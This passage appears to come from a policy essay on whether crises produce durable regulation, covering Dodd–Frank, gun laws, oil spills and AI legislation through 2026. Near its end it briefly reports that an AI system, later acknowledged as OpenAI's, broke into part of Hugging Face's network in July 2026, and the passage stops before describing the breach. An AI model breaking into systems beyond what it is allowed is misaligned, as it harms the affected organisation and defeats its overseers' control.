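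Romano adds in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024) that each crisis leaves another layer of rules on top of the last, making the system more complex and harder to understand. She proposes giving crisis laws a sunset clause, as Congress did with parts of the PATRIOT Act. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), she would combine this with a formal review once the panic has passed.

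The rescue law offers a small test of Higgs's and Romano's ideas. The Treasury extended its power to buy troubled assets until October 2010, when it expired as planned. The law also raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 until the end of 2009, but Congress later extended the higher limit, and Dodd–Frank made it permanent. Much as Higgs would have expected, the expiry dates ended the unpopular support for banks but not the popular support for depositors.

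### Delay and rollback before 2023

Dodd–Frank required regulators to write about 390 rules. Five years later, they had finished just over three-fifths of them. Regulators did not finalize the Volcker rule until December 2013, and banks did not have to comply with most of it until July 2015. Regulators had until April 2011 to restrict bonuses that encourage excessive risk at large financial firms, but they had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025.

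Much of this delay occurred while Obama was president, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain it. Coffee's theory fits well, but part of the delay may have had a more innocent cause, since five agencies had to agree on the Volcker rule and courts had struck down other rules for weak economic analysis. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares rules for banks with those for asset managers, which invest other people's money, between 2008 and 2018. James found that strictness varied between the two sectors and over time, partly because of what regulators believed regulation was for. Fading public attention alone would not explain these differences.

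Republicans won the presidency and kept both chambers of Congress in 2016, which gave them a chance to repeal the Dodd–Frank Act. The House voted in June 2017 to remove much of it, but the bill could not get 60 votes in the Senate. Congress passed a narrower law in May 2018. Dodd–Frank had automatically applied stricter standards to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The new law raised this threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion.

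The Senate passed the 2018 rollback of Dodd–Frank by 67 to 31, with support from 17 members of the Democratic caucus, and the House passed it by 258 to 159. Republican control had put the bill on the agenda, but it still needed votes from Democrats who wanted to help smaller banks. The law weakened Dodd–Frank but left most of it in place, which supports both Coffee's point that such laws become weaker and Romano's point that they are hard to repeal.

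### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months. The government protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared a wider panic.

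A Federal Reserve review published that April blamed the bank's managers first, but also the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. It found that the 2018 law and the way the Federal Reserve applied it had weakened the standards for such banks and made supervisors less assertive. Critics replied that the stress tests of the time paid little attention to rising interest rates, so the bank might have passed one. Supervisors had also noticed many of the bank's problems but failed to make it fix them. The rollback probably made the failure more likely without being its main cause.

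The failures led to little new legislation, even though depositors had come close to large losses. The Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 in June 2023 to let regulators recover pay from executives of failed banks, but the bill never became law in a Congress split between a Democratic Senate and a Republican House. The rapid rescue may also have removed the pressure to act. Most people lost nothing, and the failures soon left the front pages.

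Regulators tried to use their existing powers instead. In July 2023 they proposed to complete Basel III with rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. Banks ran a large advertising campaign against the plan and argued that it would make loans more expensive. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Democratic appointee in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, announced a revision that would have raised requirements for the very biggest banks by only about 9 percent. Lobbying had therefore weakened the proposal two months before Donald Trump's election as president stopped it.

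### The consumer bureau and capital rules since 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was the part of Dodd–Frank that depended most on who was president. Congress had tried to protect it by allowing the president to dismiss its director only for serious failings, and by funding it through the Federal Reserve rather than through yearly votes in Congress. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

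Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the staff to stop nearly all their work in February 2025. Two months later the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked most of the dismissals, and the litigation continued into 2026. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. The administration later argued that the Federal Reserve had no profits from which to pay the bureau. A judge rejected this argument, and the bureau asked for more money in January 2026.

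The bureau still exists in law, consistent with the ratchet effect, but its funding and enforcement have fallen sharply. Counting surviving statutes would not capture most of this change. Higgs and Romano are right that governments rarely abolish what they create in a crisis, but a hostile president can stop an agency from doing much of its work without abolishing it.

The capital rules have changed less. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks could borrow relative to their total assets, which reduced the capital their main subsidiaries had to hold. They also planned a milder version of the Basel III proposal for 2026, as well as stress-test changes that banks had long requested. Even so, the biggest banks entered 2026 with more than twice as much high-quality capital, relative to their risk-weighted assets, as in early 2009. Rules that many banks have built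 into their operations and that other countries share appear harder to undo than an agency whose purpose the two parties dispute.

This record seems to support Romano's diagnosis better than her case for expiry dates. Congress did act with incomplete information. It had created a commission to investigate the causes of the crisis, but passed Dodd–Frank six months before the commission reported. Critics could also fairly call the Volcker rule an off-the-rack solution, since neither Lehman nor AIG was an ordinary commercial bank. But regulators and later Congresses revised many of the rules, usually in the industry's favour, even though no expiry date required them to. If all of Dodd–Frank had expired after five years, in July 2015, a Republican House and Senate would have had to renew it. Opponents could have ended the stress tests and the consumer bureau by refusing to hold a vote.

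## Crises followed by little new law: mass shootings and Deepwater Horizon

The crises described so far all led to substantial new rules, so looking only at them overstates how often crises have that effect. Mass shootings are a better test because the United States has had so many of them, in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 is only one case, but it can be compared with the much smaller *Exxon Valdez* spill, which did lead to a major law.

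### More gun bills after shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from the fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They counted shootings in which the attacker killed at least three people other than relatives or romantic partners.

States with more shootings may also have more gun bills for unrelated reasons, such as their size. The study therefore compared each state with itself, asking whether it had more bills in the year after a shooting than in other years. States without a recent shooting showed what was happening in the country generally. In simplified form, the model is:

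E[B] = exp(α + γ + βM + δX)

E[B] is the expected number of gun bills in a given state and year. α stands for all permanent differences between that state and others, and γ for everything that affected all states that year. M is 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 otherwise. X covers other influences, such as unemployment, party control and whether the legislature met that year. This is a Poisson model, a standard choice for counts, in which each influence changes the expected number by a percentage.

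A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by an estimated 15 percent (β was about 0.143, and exp(0.143) is about 1.15). The average state had about 16 gun bills a year, so this was about 2.4 extra bills.

The result is fairly convincing because the timing of a shooting has little to do with a legislature's plans. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables Luca and his colleagues examined, only unemployment was significantly associated with shootings. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and found no effect on bills, and no single state was responsible for the result.

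Per death, mass shootings had roughly 125 times as much effect on the number of bills as ordinary gun homicides, although this estimate is imprecise. An extra hour of evening television news about guns after a shooting was associated with about 13 percent more bills. But deadlier shootings get more coverage, so it is hard to tell whether legislators were responding to the news or to the deaths.

### Looser laws under Republicans

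Most bills never become law. When Luca and colleagues looked only at enacted laws, they found that mass shootings had no significant effect on the number that tightened gun rules. The number that loosened them roughly doubled in the year after a shooting in states where Republicans controlled the legislature. Neither number changed significantly in states with Democratic legislatures.

Loosening gun laws can be a sincere response to a shooting. After a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in 2018, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry guns, and a Republican legislator argued that other people with guns stop armed attackers. Republicans also had better-organised supporters on this issue. Supporters of gun rights were more likely to write to politicians or give money, and gun-control organisations had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association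 (NRA).

The shootings therefore increased legislative activity, while party control influenced its direction. But the evidence for the second point is uneven. If party control alone decided the direction, Democratic legislatures should have passed more restrictions after shootings, and the study did not detect this. It could have missed a real increase, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Democratic legislatures runs from a fall of about 24 percent in laws tightening gun control to a rise of about 33 percent.

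The laws were also hard to classify. Pairs of coders who read a summary of each law disagreed about its effect in 47.5 percent of cases. They agreed that 872 laws tightened the rules and 312 loosened them. The average state passed a law that clearly loosened the rules only about once every four years, so even doubling that rate adds few laws.

Shootings that killed ten or more people may be different. After them, states passed significantly more laws tightening gun control, under both parties. This finding comes from only 11 combinations of state and year, too few to be reliable, but it is the study's most relevant result for a severe AI incident. Florida is an example from after the study period. In March 2018, 23 days after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, the state's Republican governor signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and let courts remove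 guns from dangerous people. A year later, Florida's Republicans allowed teachers to carry guns in school.

The study can also measure only the extra response in the state where a shooting happened. If a shooting in one state led all fifty to pass new laws, the model would attribute the change to the year, through γ, and estimate no effect of the shooting. This limit matters especially for AI because a serious incident would probably affect people in many states at once, and the national response would then matter most.

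The effects of a shooting can also take years to appear. The 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut led to the creation of Everytown for Gun Safety, which later spent heavily on state elections. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* recounts how Everytown helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia that required background checks for all gun sales. In 2020 states passed 42 laws that tightened gun rules and 14 that loosened them. Comparing one year with the next would miss cases like Virginia's, where a crisis led to a new organisation that helped elect the government that changed the law.

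### The federal gun law of 2022

For many years, Congress did even less than the states. Four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a bill to extend background checks received 54 votes in the Democratic-controlled Senate, six short of the 60 needed to end debate. In August 2019, gunmen in Texas and Ohio killed more than 30 people within a day. The Democratic House had already passed a bill on background checks, but the Republican Senate never voted on it.

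On 14 May 2022 a racist attacker killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on 25 June, 32 days after the Uvalde shooting. According to The Trace (2022), a news organisation that covers gun violence, it was the first significant gun reform bill to pass the Senate in nearly three decades.

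The act requires extra background checks on gun buyers under 21 and clarifies which sellers need a federal licence. It also narrows the "boyfriend loophole", which had let some people convicted of violence against a dating partner keep their guns. States received $750 million for crisis programmes, including "red flag" laws that let courts temporarily take guns from people who pose a danger. Many states already had such laws, and Congress had debated the boyfriend loophole only months earlier, so the negotiators had several existing proposals to draw on.

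Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers, but they needed at least ten Republican senators to end debate. CBS News reported that two Republicans, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis, negotiated the bill with two Democrats, Chris Murphy and Kyrsten Sinema. They left out a ban on assault weapons and a higher minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, which the House had just approved. Much of the money went to mental health and schools. The Senate passed the bill 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor, including their leader, Mitch McConnell.

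Fram (2022), in *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades*, attributed the sudden action to voters' revulsion at the two shootings. Fear of losing the midterms is a less likely explanation for the Republican votes, because only two of the 15 Republican senators who supported the bill were seeking re-election that year, and four were retiring. Not facing voters that year may have made it easier for the other 13 to support a bill that the NRA opposed.

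Party control still mattered. Only 14 House Republicans voted for the bill, and KERO's *President Biden signs gun safety bill following mass shootings* notes that their leader, Kevin McCarthy, had urged them to oppose it. Republicans won the House that November, and a Republican House would probably never have held the vote. It seems that the shootings changed enough minds in the Senate to pass a modest law, but that the law passed only because Democrats controlled which bills reached a vote.

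The parties' positions on AI are less settled than their positions on guns. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a result that would be hard to imagine on guns. Party control may therefore predict a legislature's response to an AI incident less well, and the views of particular leaders may matter more. Legislators could also respond by loosening rules. Just as some see armed teachers as the answer to school shootings, some could argue that defenders need more powerful AI to stop attackers who use it. If one party took up that argument after an incident and the other called for limits, the incident could divide the parties on AI.

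### Exxon Valdez and the end of a deadlock

Before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, a mixture of federal laws, state laws and international agreements governed responsibility for oil spills. The Congressional Research Service later told a Senate committee that many observers had considered this patchwork ineffective, and that Congress had tried for more than 15 years to replace it with a single law. One of the main disputes was whether federal law should allow states to set stricter rules.

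*30 Years Ago*, a history by the federal ocean agency NOAA, dates the House bill to 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez spill. Several more spills occurred while Congress was considering the bill. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made companies responsible for cleanup costs and damage up to set limits, created a fund to cover further costs, and required new tankers to have double hulls. It also settled the old dispute over whether states could impose stricter liability by allowing them to do so.

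The *Exxon Valdez* spill thus closely fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Congress had a bill and had long debated the issue, and the spill made it embarrassing to keep disagreeing. The act also appears to have worked. The Congressional Research Service (2010) found that the amount of oil spilled each year had fallen, in some cases dramatically, and credited much of the decline to the response to the *Exxon Valdez*.

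### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion killed 11 people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, almost 20 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress at the time.

The House passed the CLEAR Act on 30 July by 209 votes to 193. ENR's *House Approves Oil Spill Response Bill* lists among the bill's provisions more frequent inspections, tougher penalties and a requirement that companies pay the full cost of any offshore spill they caused. The Senate never voted on it, according to LCV, an environmental campaign group. Congress did pass a few short-term measures, and in 2012 it directed 80 percent of certain fines from the spill to restoring the Gulf coast, but it passed no comprehensive law on offshore drilling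 safety.

Two years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, members of the presidential commission that had investigated it gave the administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D for their responses (Los Angeles Times, *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, 2012).

Congress did less in 2010 than in 1990 partly because the 1990 act already existed, so the law had fewer obvious gaps. BP had also agreed in June 2010 to set aside $20 billion for claims, which made changing the old liability limit seem less urgent, and engineers had stopped the leak two weeks before the House voted. Offshore drilling employed many people on the Gulf coast, and some Democratic senators from oil states opposed unlimited liability because it could drive out smaller companies. The size of the spill does not explain the difference, and neither does party control, since Democrats had a president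 of their own party in 2010 but not in 1990.

Democrats also had little time to pass a law. The Oil Pollution Act became law 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill, but Democrats lost the House in midterm elections only 196 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The new Republican majority favoured more drilling, and the commissioners later complained that neither chamber had shown any interest in the outstanding safety issues.

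The Interior Department could act without Congress because it already had the power to regulate offshore drilling. Its Minerals Management Service had leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. A 2008 investigation had found that some of the agency's employees accepted gifts from the companies they regulated and had sex with the companies' staff. In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the agency to be broken up. By late 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another enforced safety, and a separate office collected the revenue.

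The department had issued emergency drilling rules in October 2010. Its main rule on well control came 2,201 days after the explosion, on 29 April 2016, even though Barack Obama was president throughout. The rule set stricter standards for well design and for blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well when its operators lose control. In Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013), the former commissioners had nevertheless judged that offshore drilling was already much safer because of earlier rules and the industry's own improvements.

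As after Three Mile Island, a regulator used its existing powers to do much of what Congress did not. No federal agency has comparable powers over AI. The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a more encouraging precedent for supporters of AI regulation, but only if legislators have already resolved most of their disagreements. One of the main disagreements on AI, as with oil spills before 1990, is whether a federal law should override stricter state laws.

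### The offshore rules up to 2026

Each change of party in the White House since 2017 has led to a revision of the well-control rule or a proposal to revise it. In April 2017 President Trump ordered the Interior Department to reconsider the rule, and the department weakened it in May 2019, after reportedly granting about 1,700 waivers. Environmental groups sued. The Biden administration tightened the rule again in August 2023. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* records that in February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed giving companies 120 days, instead of 90, to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer.

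These changes were smaller than one would expect from the political argument about them. The department stated in the Federal Register (2026) that the 2019 version left most of the 2016 rule unchanged. It had an interest in presenting its earlier rollback as modest, but the Biden administration also kept many of the 2019 provisions. The department estimated that the 2026 proposal would save the whole industry only $434,412 over ten years. In August 2026, the department proposed to loosen a separate 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

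The reorganisation has been less durable. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new agency. The order keeps revenue collection separate and leaves all safety regulations in force. According to the order, the main causes of the disaster were failures by the companies rather than the structure of the old agency, and separate bureaus duplicated work.

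Democrats in Congress had asked for an investigation of the plan two days earlier. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill also feared the merger could weaken safety oversight. Their concern is reasonable because officials under pressure to expand drilling will now also supervise its safety, but it is too early to know whether enforcement will suffer. The former commissioners had urged Congress in 2013 to write the post-spill structure into law. Congress never did, so Burgum could reverse most of it with a four-page order.

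## AI law before July 2026: which harms led to binding rules

Governments made a good deal of AI law between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the summer of 2026, although no AI system caused a disaster comparable to Deepwater Horizon in that period. Some of it followed a surge of public attention, some followed harm to particular people, and one executive order followed the announcement of a dangerous capability. Three American states also passed laws on frontier developers without any obvious trigger.

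| Measure | What came before it | Lag | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | 561 days | Binding |
| Biden's executive order | ChatGPT's release | 334 days | Binding until January 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Deepfakes of schoolgirls | About 19 months | Very little |
| California's SB 243 | A teenager's suicide | 355 days from the press report | Duties on companion chatbots only |
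| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Sexualised images made with Grok | About 7 months | One prohibited use |
| Trump's executive order | Claude Mythos Preview | 56 days | Voluntary |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | No single event | None to measure | Binding |

### Attention after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Commission's draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no special duties for general-purpose models. The member states' governments had begun drafting such duties before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament proposed more extensive ones in June 2023, and negotiators settled the text that December, although France, Germany and Italy had argued a few weeks earlier for leaving the most general models to codes of conduct.

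Under the final rules, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it works and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the EU adopted it on 13 June, 561 days after ChatGPT's release. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine their developers. European lawmakers had added these rules to a bill already under consideration, as Congress did with the new-drug section in 1938.

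Without new legislation to rely on, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's release. Its main requirement was that companies report safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) points out that the companies ran these tests themselves, so the order did not set up independent government testing.

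Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Trump could do this alone because Congress had never passed a law that specifically required the reports, and the Commerce Department had not finished a regulation to make them routine. This is the clearest case in AI policy of electoral turnover undoing a rule. The nuclear rules of 1980 also came from the executive branch and lasted more than four decades, but the NRC had a licensing statute behind it and a permanent staff to enforce them.

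### Deepfakes and chatbots

Two teenage girls, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, discovered in October 2023 that schoolmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Chow (2025) recounts in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* that social media companies and school boards did little to help. Berry's mother then contacted Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, whose office drafted the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

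The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Social media companies and similar platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The platforms had a year to set up a system for these requests, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The Senate, under Democratic control, passed the bill unanimously in December 2024. Congressional leaders then added it to a spending deal, which collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk urged members to reject it. The Senate, now under Republican control, passed the bill unanimously again in February 2025, and the House approved it 409 to 2 in April. The only opponents were two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, according to The Hill's *Trump signs bill cracking down on deepfake revenge porn*. Trump signed it on 19 May, about 19 months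 after the girls learned of the images.

The 2024 election probably affected the timing more than the votes. It made Cruz chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his office told Chow that Melania Trump's support was crucial in getting the House to act quickly. If Democrats had won, Congress might have favoured their DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible.

California's law on companion chatbots also followed one family's case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it at several hearings. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, 593 days after Setzer's death and 355 days after the *New York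 Times* reported the lawsuit. The report is the better starting point because few people knew of the case before then.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot in California unless they have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies have further duties to users they know are minors, including reminding them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

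The bill already had broad support in the legislature when a second death drew more attention to it. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) shows that the Senate passed a version in June 2025 and that two Assembly committees approved the bill in July, each with one vote against. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The final votes were 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. Raine's case may have influenced the governor, but it cannot explain most of the support in the legislature.

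The EU banned the use of AI to generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent, after a scandal in the winter of 2025–26. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, had made sexualised images of real women and children and spread them on the social network X. Lawmakers added the ban to a package of changes to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act. The package became law in July 2026, about seven months after the scandal broke, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The package also postponed the Act's much broader safety duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

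### Why named victims helped

These laws had an advantage over most AI proposals because legislators could meet the people the laws would protect. Balleisen's five factors include recognisable victims and villains, and experiments on charitable giving suggest why. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave about twice as much to help a named, hungry girl as to help the millions described in famine statistics. The experiments studied donors rather than legislators, but voting against a bill is presumably harder when the victim's mother is in the hearing room than when the harm is only forecast.

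The remedies were also narrow. A platform can remove an image, and a chatbot company can add a warning, without changing how anyone trains the next model. Snapchat and Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and an advocate told Chow that companies accepted it partly because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty instead. Critics warned that people could abuse the removal process to suppress lawful speech, and that the commission, which the Trump administration had weakened, might struggle to enforce the duty.

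California's legislature passed two chatbot bills that autumn. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they would not foreseeably cause certain harms. Lecher (2025), in *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*, reported that child advocates argued this bill would protect children better, but Newsom did not sign it because he worried that it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Both bills responded to the same victims but differed in the burden they placed on companies and users. Named victims seem to have led lawmakers to consider regulation, while the size of the burden helped decide which version became law.

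Even with these advantages, the American laws took one to two years, which was quick for AI legislation but far longer than the 87 days between the thalidomide story and the 1962 drug amendments. They also did little to limit frontier development. No law in this group requires a company to test a powerful model for its ability to hack or help make weapons.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Trump's order

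On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected partners. By then, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the danger, though there was no known attack or victim. Writers on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for an event like this, which falls short of catastrophe but shows a larger danger to come.

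The alarm came after the administration had spent a year removing Biden's AI safety policies. By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models might be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

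Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made similar calls. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

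Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. The text was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). One important change cut the government's review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns the government's own defences against hackers. Its section on frontier models tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises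 mandatory licensing or approval. A company can decline to take part without breaking any rule, so the scheme is not a binding constraint on frontier AI. The bills in Congress for mandatory federal review would go much further.

Mythos clearly contributed to the order. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that planning began after Anthropic's announcement, and the order's emphasis on hacking matches what alarmed officials. Party control did not change between the announcement and the order. Trump had also revoked Biden's order, so it is hard to explain why he signed this one without some new event.

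However, Mythos was only part of the cause. According to one source cited by Axios, a related White House plan to test models that government bodies use was in progress before Mythos appeared. The Commerce Department had made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under Biden. Scientific American (2026) describes Mythos as only part of the inspiration for the May draft. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A similar alarm would therefore probably have followed within weeks even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

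Mythos therefore explains the timing and subject of the order better than its form. Lobbying and Trump's dislike of regulation did more to make the order voluntary, since others in his coalition wanted much stricter rules. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to require testing and approval before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79 percent favoured government testing before release. Without a visible disaster, these voters had less influence over the decision than a few people who could call the president.

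The White House also restricted Mythos informally. Kahn cites press reports that it stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, while applying less scrutiny to OpenAI's similar model. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that leaving such decisions to private negotiation is dangerous, because after a real attack the government would have to improvise under pressure and would probably regulate too much. Sacks's worry that the scheme could become compulsory is also reasonable, despite the disclaimer, because once the government has a test for dangerous models and a process for examining them, a future Congress would already have part of a proposal.

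### State laws on frontier developers

The laws that bind American frontier developers most directly did not follow a disaster. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He also asked three experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of how the state should regulate AI.

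*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that governments can reasonably act before anyone has observed the harm they fear. It gave the example that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The report recommended combining evidence of actual harm with simulations, adversarial testing of models and lessons from other industries.

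Bommasani and colleagues describe a crisis that led to little reform. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and infected 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him under an existing law, but the design weaknesses that researchers had warned about remained and became much harder to fix as the internet grew. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a policy window can close before anyone uses it. They also discuss tobacco and oil companies, whose own research confirmed dangers that the companies publicly disputed. They concluded that governments would have known more, and sooner, if the companies had been required to disclose that research.

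These examples are somewhat one-sided, because the warnings in each proved right. A fairer test would include technologies that experts feared and that proved harmless. But the report mainly recommended ways to get more information: published safety practices, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports. These are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, since they help governments find that out.

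SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, followed much of this advice. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill exactly a year before, and no disaster or change in party control came in between. But the bill had changed from one that could make developers liable for failing to prevent harm to one that mostly required them to disclose their practices. California legislators also considered bills on independent assessment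 of AI, including SB 813 and AB 1405.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the strictest provision, which would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee the developers. These requirements take effect in January 2027.

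On 6 July 2026, five days before the July breach began, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which puts safety duties on large frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues had noted a year earlier that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills requiring companies to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits.

These three laws are good evidence against the claim that only crises lead to binding rules, but weaker evidence that foresight can produce strict ones. Drug laws require approval for new drugs, but none of these laws requires approval before a company trains or releases a model, and companies write their own safety frameworks. Events also helped the laws pass to some degree. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and Mythos had been in the news for three months by the time Pritzker signed SB 315.

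Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states throughout, so electoral turnover explains none of the laws. Democratic control may have made the laws possible, but Newsom's veto shows that it was not enough. Federal law could still override these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not revoke them himself as he had revoked Biden's order.

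## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the response of governments

On 16 July 2026, ten days after Illinois enacted its law on frontier developers, Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the system was its own. The breach is the closest thing so far to a test of whether an AI incident leads to binding rules. By 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, members of Congress had introduced several bills and six companies had signed an accord with President Trump, but the federal government had not adopted any binding rules on frontier AI.

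### The breach and how it became known

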